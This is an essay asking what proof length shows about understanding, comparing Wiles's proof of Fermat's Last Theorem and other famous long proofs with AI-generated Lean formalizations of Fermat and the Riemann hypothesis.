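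Wiles's repair of his proof is a good example of one of the abilities that make up understanding. He knew what the broken step was for, so he could look for a replacement. In *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles* (Raussen and Skau, 2016), he describes years of discarding what doesn't work, until you have seen enough to find another way even after a mistake. Someone who had assembled the manuscript without knowing why it needed an upper bound would have had little idea where to look.

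The repair, which took him a year and help from several people, also shows that his understanding had limits. In the same interview he says other mathematicians have since made arguments like his original one work in every neighbouring case, but not in the one he needed. Nobody has a real explanation for the exception yet.

### What convinced the experts

The proof's length probably didn't impress the experts, since almost none of those who heard Wiles's three lectures in Cambridge had seen the manuscript. Mazur, who was there, was struck by "how many new ideas were presented". Ribet, like many mathematicians, had thought the conjecture completely inaccessible. In the documentary he describes the obvious plan of counting elliptic curves and modular curves to show that there are equally many, and says that nobody could see how to count them until Wiles introduced the right technique.

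Other people could explain the strategy even while the proof had a gap. Karl Rubin and Alice Silverberg did so for nonexperts in the 24-page *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures* (1994). Parts of the work also remained valid despite the gap. The comparison of the two numbers still showed that infinitely many families of elliptic curves were modular, whereas mathematicians had previously known this for only finitely many.

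A referee couldn't have judged from its length whether the proof was right, because the flawed manuscript was long too. The correctness of the final version is some evidence of Wiles's care, since a careless author would probably have failed. But his first version contained a serious error that took a determined reader to find. Katz and the other referees did some of the checking that Lean does for an AI system, but much more slowly.

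Cheng and McLarty give length a small part in their account of what makes the proof deep. They judge proofs by difficulty, originality, fruitfulness, unity and explanatory power, and count length as one aspect of technical difficulty. Their example of a technically massive but conceptually shallow proof is the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem. The citation for Wiles's 2016 Abel Prize singles out his modularity lifting technique, the method of getting from the mod 3 representation to the whole curve.

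Very few people could read the proof at first, so experts were not convinced by all having read it. Katz needed two months for his part, even though he was an expert in the relevant mathematics and could email Wiles whenever he got stuck. MIT's *Fermat's Last Theorem* (2022), the last lecture of a course on elliptic curves, still gave only an overview and left out the details as beyond the scope of the course. A proof can be surveyable and still be out of reach for nearly everyone when it first appears. Afterwards, Wiles answered questions, and other specialists learned the argument well enough to teach it and improve it.

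### What other people did with the method

Wiles correctly predicted in his introduction that his method would be well suited to proving that all elliptic curves over the rational numbers are modular. Calegari (2021) explains in *Reciprocity in the Langlands Program Since Fermat's Last Theorem* that the remaining difficulty was with curves that behave badly at the prime 3. Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor dealt with some of them, and a new theory by Christophe Breuil made the worst cases manageable. The four published a proof of the full modularity theorem in 2001.

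Mathematicians then applied the method well beyond elliptic curves. Taylor adapted it to prove modularity after enlarging the number system, a weaker result that is often easier to prove. This approach became crucial to the proof of the Sato–Tate conjecture, which describes how solution counts like those in the example above are distributed. *Modularity theorems for abelian surfaces* (2025) is part of the same line of work, on higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves.

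These results came too late to convince anyone in 1993, but they are strong evidence that the idea was new and useful for more than one equation. The proof's length is not evidence of either. A 129-page calculation that worked only for the Frey curve would also have proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would have given other number theorists much less to use.

Later work also simplified parts of the proof. Wiles had relied on some difficult theorems about the spaces of modular forms on which his Hecke rings act. Diamond and Kazuhiro Fujiwara independently found a way to avoid them, and their argument gave new proofs of those theorems. Christopher Skinner and Wiles found a way around Ribet's result where the lifting argument had used it. So some of the original length came from what nobody, including Wiles, yet understood about the method.

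Mark Kisin later removed another condition that had seemed essential. He told Calegari that he would never have started if he had known more about what people thought the method required. Wiles also did not foresee everything his method could do. In Cambridge he introduced it as orthogonal to Jean-Pierre Serre's conjecture about which representations come from modular forms. Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger later proved that conjecture, with the Taylor–Wiles method at the core of their proof.

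## What do other very long human proofs show?

At 129 pages, Wiles's proof isn't especially long. Some human proofs run to several hundred pages, and one runs to more than 10,000. These proofs are long for very different reasons.

### Length that a better idea removed

The quadratic formula uses a square root, and similar formulas solve equations of degree three and four. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a two-volume book of about 500 pages arguing that no such general formula exists for degree five, whatever kinds of root it uses. Most mathematicians ignored him. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel published a six-page proof of the same result.

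A modern version of the main idea is shorter still. The coefficients of an equation don't change if we rearrange its five solutions. A formula starts from the coefficients and takes a root r, where rᵖ = s. If no rearrangement that moves three solutions around in a cycle changes s, then each of these rearrangements can at most multiply r by a pth root of 1.

Suppose we perform a cycle A, then a cycle B, then undo A, then undo B. The multipliers cancel, so r ends up unchanged. But if A and B have exactly one solution in common, the four moves together make another cycle of three, and we can produce every cycle of three this way. So no cycle of three changes r. The same argument applies to each later root that the formula takes. The formula can therefore never produce a single solution, because some cycles of three change any given solution. The argument doesn't rule out the formulas of degree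 four, because two cycles of three with exactly one solution in common need five solutions.

The argument works only if we can write r in terms of the five solutions, since otherwise rearranging them has no definite effect on r. Ruffini took this for granted in his 500-page proof, but Abel proved it in his six-page one.

The contrast is a little unfair to Ruffini, who had to develop much of the theory of permutations himself because group theory didn't exist yet. Abel was paying for the printing and shortened his proof to save money, and the fuller version he published in 1826 takes 20 pages. Still, the extra length of Ruffini's proof isn't evidence that he understood the problem better than Abel did.

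A better idea can also make a theorem more general while shortening its proof. In 1905 Emanuel Lasker took 98 pages to prove that ideals of polynomials, a kind of algebraic object, break up into simpler ones. In 1921 Emmy Noether saw that the argument needs only one property of polynomials: a sequence of ideals, each larger than the one before, must end. Modern proofs take less than a page and cover every system with that property.

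### Length spread over many authors

A group is a collection of moves that we can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Many finite groups break up into smaller ones, roughly as whole numbers break up into primes. Mathematicians call a group "simple" if it doesn't break up this way.

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every group with an odd number of elements breaks up into simple groups of the most basic kind, in which every element is a repetition of a single move. They assumed that a smallest exception existed and worked out its structure in increasing detail until they reached a contradiction. The proof took 255 pages, over ten times what group theorists had previously considered a long paper.

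Other group theorists later reworked the proof in two books, which simplify many steps but together are about as long as the original. A team led by Georges Gonthier then spent six years formalizing this version in Coq, another proof assistant, and finished in 2012 with about 150,000 lines. Much of that is a general library of algebra that the team had to build first. The proof's length seems to come from its method, since specialists who understood it well and wanted to simplify it did not make it much shorter.

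The Feit–Thompson theorem was an early step in a much larger project, the classification of finite simple groups. Every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof of this classification, in several hundred articles that total between 10,000 and 20,000 pages.

Like Feit and Thompson, the mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups reasoned about a smallest exception, in this case a simple group missing from the list. By the Feit–Thompson theorem, this group must contain a move that cancels itself when done twice. The moves that can be done before or after it with the same result form a smaller group, so all of that group's simple pieces are on the list. The mathematicians then had to consider each form this smaller group could take and show that the supposedly missing group was on the list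 after all. Because the list contains so many groups, there were a great many cases.

Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work on classifying the finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. But one case, the quasithin groups, relied on a long manuscript that its author never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. By then, most mathematicians had relied on the theorem for about twenty years, even though its proof was incomplete.

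Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon started a second-generation proof that they expected to take about 5,000 pages. The first volume appeared in 1994 and the tenth in 2023. They could save space because they knew the final list from the start and could plan the cases together, whereas the original authors often proved overlapping results without knowing what others would need.

No one person wrote the original proof, and very few have understood all of it. Each author needed to understand one part and know the results of the other parts. Mathematicians in many fields now use the classification without having read the proof. So a group can complete a correct proof of 10,000 pages even if no individual understands it all. The proof's length is therefore weak evidence of how well any one of them understood it.

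### Length that comes from checking cases

Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879. It was accepted for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a correct proof in 1976, which filled 139 pages and used over a thousand hours of computer time.

Appel and Haken proved the four colour theorem by showing that there is no smallest map that would need five colours. Any map must contain a country with at most five neighbours. If a country has three neighbours or fewer, we can remove it, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that its neighbours don't use. Kempe found a valid way to recolour the map when the country has four neighbours, but his method for five failed. Appel and Haken replaced this last case with a list of larger arrangements of countries, nearly 1,500 in its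 final version. They showed that every smallest counterexample must contain at least one of these arrangements, and used a computer to show that none of them can occur in one.

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check this proof in the 1990s, but gave up and made their own. They used the same strategy, but better choices cut the number of arrangements by more than half, to 633. Gonthier formalized the new proof in Coq in 2005. It still gives no short explanation of why four colours are enough, though a reader can understand the strategy without checking the arrangements.

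The Kepler conjecture has a similar proof. The conjecture is that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998 with his student Samuel Ferguson. They reduced the problem to about 5,000 arrangements of balls around a central one and used about 100,000 computer optimisations to rule out denser packings. The proof consisted of 250 pages and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

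The *Annals of Mathematics* asked 12 referees to check Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After four years they said they were 99% certain that it was correct, but they couldn't check all the computer work. Hales responded by organising a formal proof, which he and 21 collaborators finished in 2014. They also found and corrected errors in the original text. *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Bailey, 2026) treats the formal proof as a forerunner of the recent AI work. It removed the referees' remaining doubt, but it was not meant to give a simpler reason why stacking spheres in a pyramid packs them most densely.

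Hales's proof is about ten times as long as Maryna Viazovska's 2016 proof for eight dimensions, a space nobody can picture. In about 25 pages, Viazovska proved that a known packing of balls is the densest possible in that space. She used modular forms to construct a single function that sets an upper limit on the density of every packing, and this limit equals the density of the known one. Nobody had such a function for three dimensions, so Hales had to examine the arrangements. The difference in length is therefore poor evidence that Hales understood his problem better than Viazovska understood hers.

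By far the largest of these proofs solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

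There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour those numbers, which is too many to try. The three divided the problem into about a million smaller ones, each with some of the colours already chosen, and ran a program on 800 processors for two days. For each smaller problem, the program recorded a chain of deductions showing that no colouring works. The records came to about 200 terabytes. A compressed 68-gigabyte version is enough to regenerate them, and other researchers later checked the result with a program they had formally proved reliable.

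People learned from this that the answer is 7,825, and something about how to divide up large searches, but not what is special about 7,825 or what would happen with three colours. In 2017 Heule announced a proof of 2 petabytes, ten times as large, for a similar problem about sums. The larger size isn't evidence that his program understood that problem any better.

Sometimes a person later finds an argument that proves more than such a search. Paul Erdős posed a problem about endless sequences of +1s and −1s, in which a running total is kept of the terms at a chosen spacing (every third term, say). He asked whether, for any sequence and any limit, some spacing takes the total beyond that limit, positive or negative. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a computer to show that a sequence of 1,161 terms can't keep all its totals between −2 and 2. Their proof took up 13 gigabytes, later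 cut to 850 megabytes. A year later Terence Tao proved in 29 pages that the answer is yes for every limit, not just 2. His proof doesn't give the figure of 1,161, so the computation still adds something.

### Length without acceptance

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, which is less than 32. According to the conjecture, c is rarely much larger than this product. More exactly, for any fixed power above 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

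In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, over 500 pages in total, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture with a new theory called inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Scientific American's *Math Mystery* reports that specialists in the nearest fields were as baffled as everyone else. One of them was Ivan Fesenko, who later became a prominent supporter of the theory. The papers were difficult partly because of their length and partly because Mochizuki had invented much of the vocabulary, which readers had to learn first.

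Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited Mochizuki in March 2018 to discuss the proof. They concluded that it breaks down at Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, the inequality from which the abc conjecture is supposed to follow. Mochizuki's argument uses several copies of the same objects, including the real numbers, and compares quantities measured in different copies. Scholze and Stix argued that keeping track of how the copies correspond requires scaling factors, which make the inequality too weak to prove anything. Mochizuki replied that they had merged copies that his theory needs to keep apart. He still defended that distinction in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025).

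A journal published by Mochizuki's own institute printed the papers in 2021, but that didn't settle the matter. The physicist and blogger Peter Woit wrote in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that mathematicians had moved on after 2018, apart from a small circle based mostly in Kyoto and Nottingham. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Kirti Joshi also finds a gap in Mochizuki's theory, but he offers a different version of the theory that he thinks has the missing ingredient.

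Lean could in principle be used to check whether the disputed step is valid. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents preliminary work towards a formal proof, including skeletal code for the step to Corollary 3.12, which sets out the structure of the argument but doesn't yet prove it. Mochizuki wants to use Lean to communicate the argument as well as to verify it, which makes sense when the two sides can't agree on what the argument is.

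The conjecture may be settled by a different proof. On December 7, 2026, Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had proved it, making heavy use of Claude. According to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026), he had at first released only the statements of his results, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Even if the new proof is correct, it won't show that Mochizuki's proof is correct.

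The length of Mochizuki's papers, 500 pages, doesn't help decide whether he or his critics are right, because the papers would be about as long in either case. They could be long because he built a deep theory that others have failed to grasp or, if Scholze and Stix are right, because he built an elaborate theory around a step that doesn't work.

Alessandro Masullo's manuscript *The Music of the Primes* is even longer, at 940 pages. It is a draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis from the zeta function to a family of related functions. Masullo began the work as a graduate student at Stanford and spent about 12 years on it. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft on November 20, 2026, a few hours after Alpöge announced the AI proof. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described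 it as "all human, with no AI" and said that Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been studying it for months and that it looked good so far.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (财联社, 2026) gives the fullest account of the problems. Readers doubted a key calculation and found an inference that doesn't hold. The draft had only placeholder text where it should have derived its final conclusion.

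Masullo had not chosen to release the draft. He said that it wasn't fit to circulate, that he knew it contained many errors, and that he had planned to spend about another year on it. Conrad said it was undergoing major revision. The problems therefore don't show that the approach is hopeless or that Masullo doesn't understand the subject.

They do show that a length of 940 pages is little evidence of whether a proof works. Much of the length has other causes. The first six chapters, over 300 pages, mostly develop an approach that goes back to John Tate's 1950 doctoral thesis, according to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026). The last appendix adds about 100 pages. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician who has worked extensively on similar material, thought it could be much shorter, because much of it is standard for category theorists and topologists. A number theorist might be glad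 to have it all in one place.

### Comparing the cases

| Proof | Length | Main cause of length | Accepted? | Later shortened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruffini, degree-five equations | About 500 pages | Undeveloped theory | No, it had a gap | Yes, Abel's complete proof took 6 pages |
| Feit–Thompson | 255 pages | Detailed study of a possible exception | Yes | Simplified, but not much shorter |
| Finite simple groups | 10,000–20,000 pages | Many cases and many authors | Yes | Partly, to a planned 5,000 pages |
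| Four-colour theorem | 139 pages and nearly 1,500 computer-checked cases | Cases | Yes | Yes, to 633 cases |
| Kepler conjecture | 250 pages and 3 gigabytes | Cases | Yes, beyond doubt after the formal proof | Simplified for formalization |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples | About 200 terabytes | Computer search | Yes | Only as a compressed file |
| Mochizuki, abc | Over 500 pages | A new theory | Not generally | No |
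| Masullo, generalized Riemann hypothesis | 940 pages | Background material and a new argument | No, under revision | Not yet |

The proofs that mathematicians accepted were accepted after specialists had checked them or a program had done the part that people couldn't, and never because they were long. The longest proof in the table explains the least, and the two longest by a single author are not accepted.

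We can't use the table to estimate how often long proofs are correct, because it lists famous cases, not a random sample. Reading a long proof takes so much work that people usually do it only if the theorem matters a great deal, whereas they may read a short proof of a minor result. So the long proofs we remember are unusually important, which makes length look more closely connected with depth than it is.

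Length doesn't show that a proof is correct. In 1968 Pyotr Novikov and Sergei Adian published a valid proof of over 300 pages that certain infinite groups exist, which solved a problem posed by William Burnside. John Britton later published a proof of similar length, 282 pages, on the same problem, but it had a serious gap.

In 1894, Johann Gustav Hermes finished a manuscript of over 200 pages on how to draw a regular polygon with 65,537 sides using only a ruler and compass. Carl Friedrich Gauss had already shown that this was possible. People remember the manuscript mainly as a curiosity.

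## Why does the same theorem take 129 pages in one form and 13 million lines in another?

Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean between August 7 and August 17, 2026, following Wiles's argument in the version that Darmon, Diamond and Taylor wrote up. The short proof and the long one therefore share their main ideas, so comparing them can help show what proof length measures.

Number theorists have understood this argument for about thirty years. Nobody is going to read 13 million lines of Lean, but the same argument also exists in 129 pages. So a proof can be far too long to read even though people understand its mathematics very well.

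Asher had AI agents compare parts of the Lean code with the papers behind it. They found the same broad strategy, but some definitions differ and some intermediate results cover only the Frey curve. Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, for example, define a modular elliptic curve geometrically, through maps from other curves. The Lean definition requires only that the curve's solution counts match the coefficients of a modular form, and Asher found no proof in the code that the two definitions are equivalent. Claude also proved the theorems of Mazur, of Ribet, and of Langlands and Tunnell only in the cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. These restrictions should make the Lean proof shorter, so they can't explain its length.

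### The run

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the project began with Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools. The first attempts failed. The agents, copies of the model that each worked on their own task, made some early progress but then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

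Claude succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps theorems in a shared graph. DAPLab (2026), Peng's lab at Columbia, helped build the platform and says it tracks which results depend on which. According to *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an agent proving a theorem can assume statements that nobody has proved yet. Lean checks that the theorem follows from them, and each one becomes a separate task that any agent can take on. When agents have proved them all, the platform marks the theorem as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so an agent can use a statement without looking at its proof.

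The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* treats the platform as the only change between failure and success. This is a slightly stronger claim than Anthropic makes, but the early obstacle does seem to have been organisational rather than mathematical.

Anthropic reports that dozens of agents worked in parallel for 11 days and produced about six billion output tokens. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and at Claude Fable 5.1's list price the tokens would have cost $300,000. Peng's mathematical input consisted of occasional remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

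A longer account, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, states that people wrote no Lean during the run except the one-line statement of the theorem. But besides Mathlib and the published argument, Claude had two earlier human formalization projects to draw on, and it adapted 106 files from them.

An agent proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on August 17. The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, each used only within its own file. It is about 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

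### Where 100,000 lines per page come from

The 13-million-line proof has about 100,000 lines for each of the 129 pages of Wiles's proof, partly because Claude also had to prove the cited results that Mathlib lacked. One of them is a 1977 theorem of Mazur's about points on elliptic curves, and Mazur's paper, at 154 pages, is longer than Wiles's proof.

Buzzard (2026), in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, estimated that a full formalization would have to cover about 2,000 pages of technical mathematics, roughly 15 times the 129 pages. The estimate is only a rough guide to Claude's proof, because Buzzard was planning his own project, which follows a more modern route. With 2,000 pages as the base, the ratio falls to about 6,500 lines per page.

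A Lean proof must also include every step. One case of Mazur's theorem depends on the elliptic curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15, which has only three points with rational coordinates, namely (5, 9), (5, −10) and the zero point. The point (5, 9) is on the curve because 81 + 9 = 90 and 125 + 25 − 45 − 15 = 90. A paper can leave that arithmetic to the reader and cite published tables for the fact that there are no other points. In its notes, Claude did the arithmetic and credited that fact to John Cremona, who compiled such tables. Lean doesn't accept a citation to a table as proof, so the formal proof has to show both that the points are on the curve and that there are no others.

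Other AI formalizations give some idea of how much this adds. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026), 30,000 agents formalized a graduate textbook on combinatorics. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) formalized much of a topology textbook using a different proof assistant with only a basic library. Formalizations by Prove2Me users include a research paper on filling in missing entries of a matrix and a theorem about randomized computation from lecture notes.

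| What the AI formalized | Pages | Lines | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook (Gloeckle and colleagues) | Over 500 | 130,000 | About 260 |
| Topology textbook, large parts (Urban) | 241 | 160,000 | About 660 |
| Matrix paper (Chen and colleagues) | 56 | 81,000 | About 1,400 |
| Theorem from lecture notes (Chen and colleagues) | 3 | 55,000 | About 18,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, with the cited literature | About 2,000 | 13 million | About 6,500 |
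| Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles's proof alone | 129 | 13 million | About 100,000 |

The three pages of lecture notes probably needed so many lines because, like Wiles's 129 pages, they rely on many results they don't prove. The combinatorics textbook is largely self-contained, and its ratio is the lowest.

Even formal proofs of the same theorem can vary a lot in length. People proved Urysohn's metrization theorem, a standard result in topology, in 275 lines, while two AI versions took 1,196 and 2,174. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) attributes such differences between the AI versions to what each library already contained and how much of each proof was in separate lemmas.

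About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines, or 19%, are generated boilerplate with no mathematical content. Much of it switches off some of Lean's automatic features so that each proof always runs under the same conditions. These settings make up 31% of the proof when measured in bytes.

Duplication also makes the proof longer. Dozens of agents worked at once without waiting for each other and proved each theorem in isolation, so they often wrote out a lemma that another file already contained. By Claude's own count, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word copies of material elsewhere in the proof, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

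The failed early attempts contributed about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines, or roughly 700,000. We can't count these lines as waste, because a failed attempt can still contain correct lemmas that the final proof uses.

The boilerplate and the copies make up about two fifths of the lines, if they don't overlap. Without them, there would still be about 60,000 lines per page of Wiles's proof, so the waste that Anthropic and Claude measured explains less than a factor of two in the difference in length. The cited literature explains a factor of about 15, if Buzzard's estimate is right.

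That leaves about 4,000 lines per page of the literature, roughly 3 to 15 times as many as in the first three rows of the table. Nobody has measured how much of the difference comes from harder mathematics, background outside the 2,000 pages, or arguments that are longer than necessary.

The proof is long mainly because it contains so many separate results, which aren't especially long individually. Without boilerplate, it averages about 19 lines per theorem or lemma, compared with about 22 lines per declaration (a theorem, lemma or definition) for Gloeckle and colleagues. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file, but that still leaves hundreds of thousands.

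Regardless of its length, the proof is hard to read partly because the released version leaves out the notes that the agents wrote in the code. Those notes mixed mathematics with bookkeeping.

### What Claude's reasoning shows

The excerpts from Claude's reasoning that Anthropic published are better evidence of understanding than the line count, but they have serious limits. Claude chose most of them, and Anthropic did not independently verify their mathematics. They total a few thousand words from a run that produced six billion tokens, so they can show what Claude sometimes did but not how often.

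On day 5, while checking the step that uses Taylor and Wiles's auxiliary primes, Claude tried to remember why the prime 5 needs special care. It first recalled only fragments of the original papers, and then the reason. The step needs a certain group to be zero, and for the prime 5 a closely related group is nonzero.

Claude then argued that this does no harm. It would cause trouble only if the group of all rearrangements of five objects, or the group of even rearrangements, had a cyclic group of four elements as a quotient (a simplified version of the group). Neither does, since the largest commutative quotient of the first has two elements and that of the second has one. That last step is correct. Claude didn't discover the problem with 5, which specialists already knew about, but knowing why a condition matters is part of being able to explain a proof.

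In another excerpt, Claude had planned an argument that assumed the coefficients of certain series have bounded denominators. Another agent objected, and Claude checked an example whose series contains the factor 1/(1 + q/p). This factor expands to 1 − q/p + q²/p² − …, so the denominators p, p², p³, … grow without limit. Claude dropped the argument but noted that the statement it was trying to prove might still be true, a distinction that is essential for repairing a proof.

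On day 6, about five hours after finishing the part of the proof based on Mazur's work, Claude worked out which of Mazur's arguments it had followed. A human reviewer had remarked that it wasn't the usual one, from 1978. Claude reread the statements, agreed, and identified it as the 1977 argument, which derives a contradiction by showing that a certain element must be zero, although its order, the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms, is greater than 1.

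For p = 17 the fraction is 4/3, so the order is 4 and the argument works, but for p = 13 the fraction is 1 and there is no contradiction. Claude noted that the argument covers 11 and every prime from 17 up, and that the smaller primes need separate treatment. It could explain the structure of a finished branch, but only after someone prompted it, and it had apparently completed the branch without needing that overview.

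One excerpt shows that a proof's length may not reflect the insight of whoever wrote it. Claude wanted to prove that the number of symmetries in a group, n, divides another number, m. After some failed ideas, it saw that m counts the zeros of a function on a circle, and that the symmetries move these zeros around without leaving any fixed. The zeros therefore fall into sets of n, so n divides m. Claude called this "a beautiful route" but went back to its original plan because the project didn't yet have the theorem needed to count the zeros. Nothing in the final proof shows that Claude had seen the other argument.

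Claude also made basic mistakes. On the last day it approved a lemma that relied on cancelling multiplication by r from both sides of an equation between maps, which isn't valid in general. If P is a non-zero point with rP = 0, then f and f + P are different maps, but multiplying either by r gives the same result. After another agent objected, Claude rechecked its argument, found the error and decided to post a correction. Earlier that day, a reviewing agent had approved a different false lemma because it had reasoned through a case instead of computing it.

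Taken at face value, the excerpts show Claude explaining, repairing and varying parts of a difficult proof, and making errors that other agents caught. Many read like the working notes of a capable specialist. None shows Claude understanding something about Wiles's argument that the experts don't.

### Buzzard's assessment

Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" in a comment to Anthropic. He said it showed that AI formalizations are now robust enough to build on. The proof is itself an example, since its later parts depend on many layers of earlier ones.

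In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he also writes that mathematically the work "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he can tell, the Lean version faithfully follows the early literature.

He was impressed that AI agents could formalize thousands of pages of mathematics in 11 days. He expects the same methods to expose gaps in published papers, including results that authors assume because they are "known to the experts".

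Buzzard will continue his own project. He had promised to add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, which would not accept Claude's code in its present form. He had also promised a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts Anthropic will write one.

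## What does the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis show?

Claude had Wiles's argument to follow when it formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody had an argument for the Riemann hypothesis, so the November 2026 proof could be much stronger evidence of what Claude understands.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of s is greater than 1, and which extends to every other complex number except 1. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero of this function has real part ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

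### The release and the checks

On November 20, Alpöge posted 175,187 Lean files with a four-page note that describes the argument only in fragments. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers found about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the files and no comments.

According to the online map *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two of the files contain everything that Alpöge claimed, and the other 175,185 supply the proofs. He and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and the same result for Dirichlet L-functions, which are like the zeta function but with different coefficients. One of them is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which helps mathematicians compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3.

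Within a day, dozens of people had independently compiled the code and obtained the same proof file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, records his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). He found that the final theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations and on no axioms beyond Lean's usual three. Volunteers also combined the proof with an earlier formalization to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that mathematicians already knew was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. This is a useful test of whether the hypothesis was stated correctly in Lean, because a subtly wrong version would probably not have fitted the earlier work.

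On the day of the release, J. L. Nielsen objected that some conditions in the middle of the code are trivially true, which prompted the audit *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026). But a trivial condition can't make the proof wrong. A lemma that establishes something that always holds is useless but still true, and the kernel has checked that the final theorem follows from what remains.

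### From prime numbers to zeros

The argument consists of a hard estimate about prime numbers and a fairly standard deduction from it, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code.

Each number n has weight log p if it is a power of a prime p, and weight 0 otherwise. Multiplying each weight by y/n − 1 and adding the results for all n up to y gives a total close to y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π, where γ is about 0.577. For y = 10, the total is 9.11 and the formula gives 9.09.

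Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the gap between the total and the formula. A zero with real part 0.7 would add a wave whose height grows like y to the power 0.7. If every nontrivial zero has real part ½, the waves grow only like √y, and the gap stays below about 0.046√y.

The proof needs only an upper bound on the gap, because a wave goes up as well as down. If the gap stays below y to the power ½ + ε for every positive ε, however small, then no wave can grow like y to the power 0.7. According to the guide, the bound has to hold only from Y to Y to the power 1.5, for arbitrarily large values of Y.

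Waves from different zeros could partly cancel, so the proof separates them with a Mellin transform, an integral that turns each wave into a separate point where the result becomes infinite. A bound on the prime sum rules out such points, and therefore zeros, to the right of ½. The nontrivial zeros come in pairs, s and 1 − s, so there are none to the left of ½ either.

### From Stepanov's method to the prime sum

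The hard part is the one-sided bound, and the idea for it comes from a simpler problem. For the elliptic curve in the section on Wiles, the numbers of solutions modulo 2, 3, 5 and 7 differ from those primes by 2, 1, 1 and 2. The counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for this curve is that the difference is never more than 2√p for any prime p. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that this bound holds, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove bounds of this kind.

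Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times over at every solution, in the sense that (x − 3)⁴ vanishes four times at 3, which makes 3 a zero of multiplicity 4. A nonzero polynomial can't have more zeros, counted with multiplicity, than its degree, so the number of solutions is at most the degree divided by the multiplicity. If a polynomial of degree 1,200 vanishes ten times at every solution, for example, there are at most 120 solutions.

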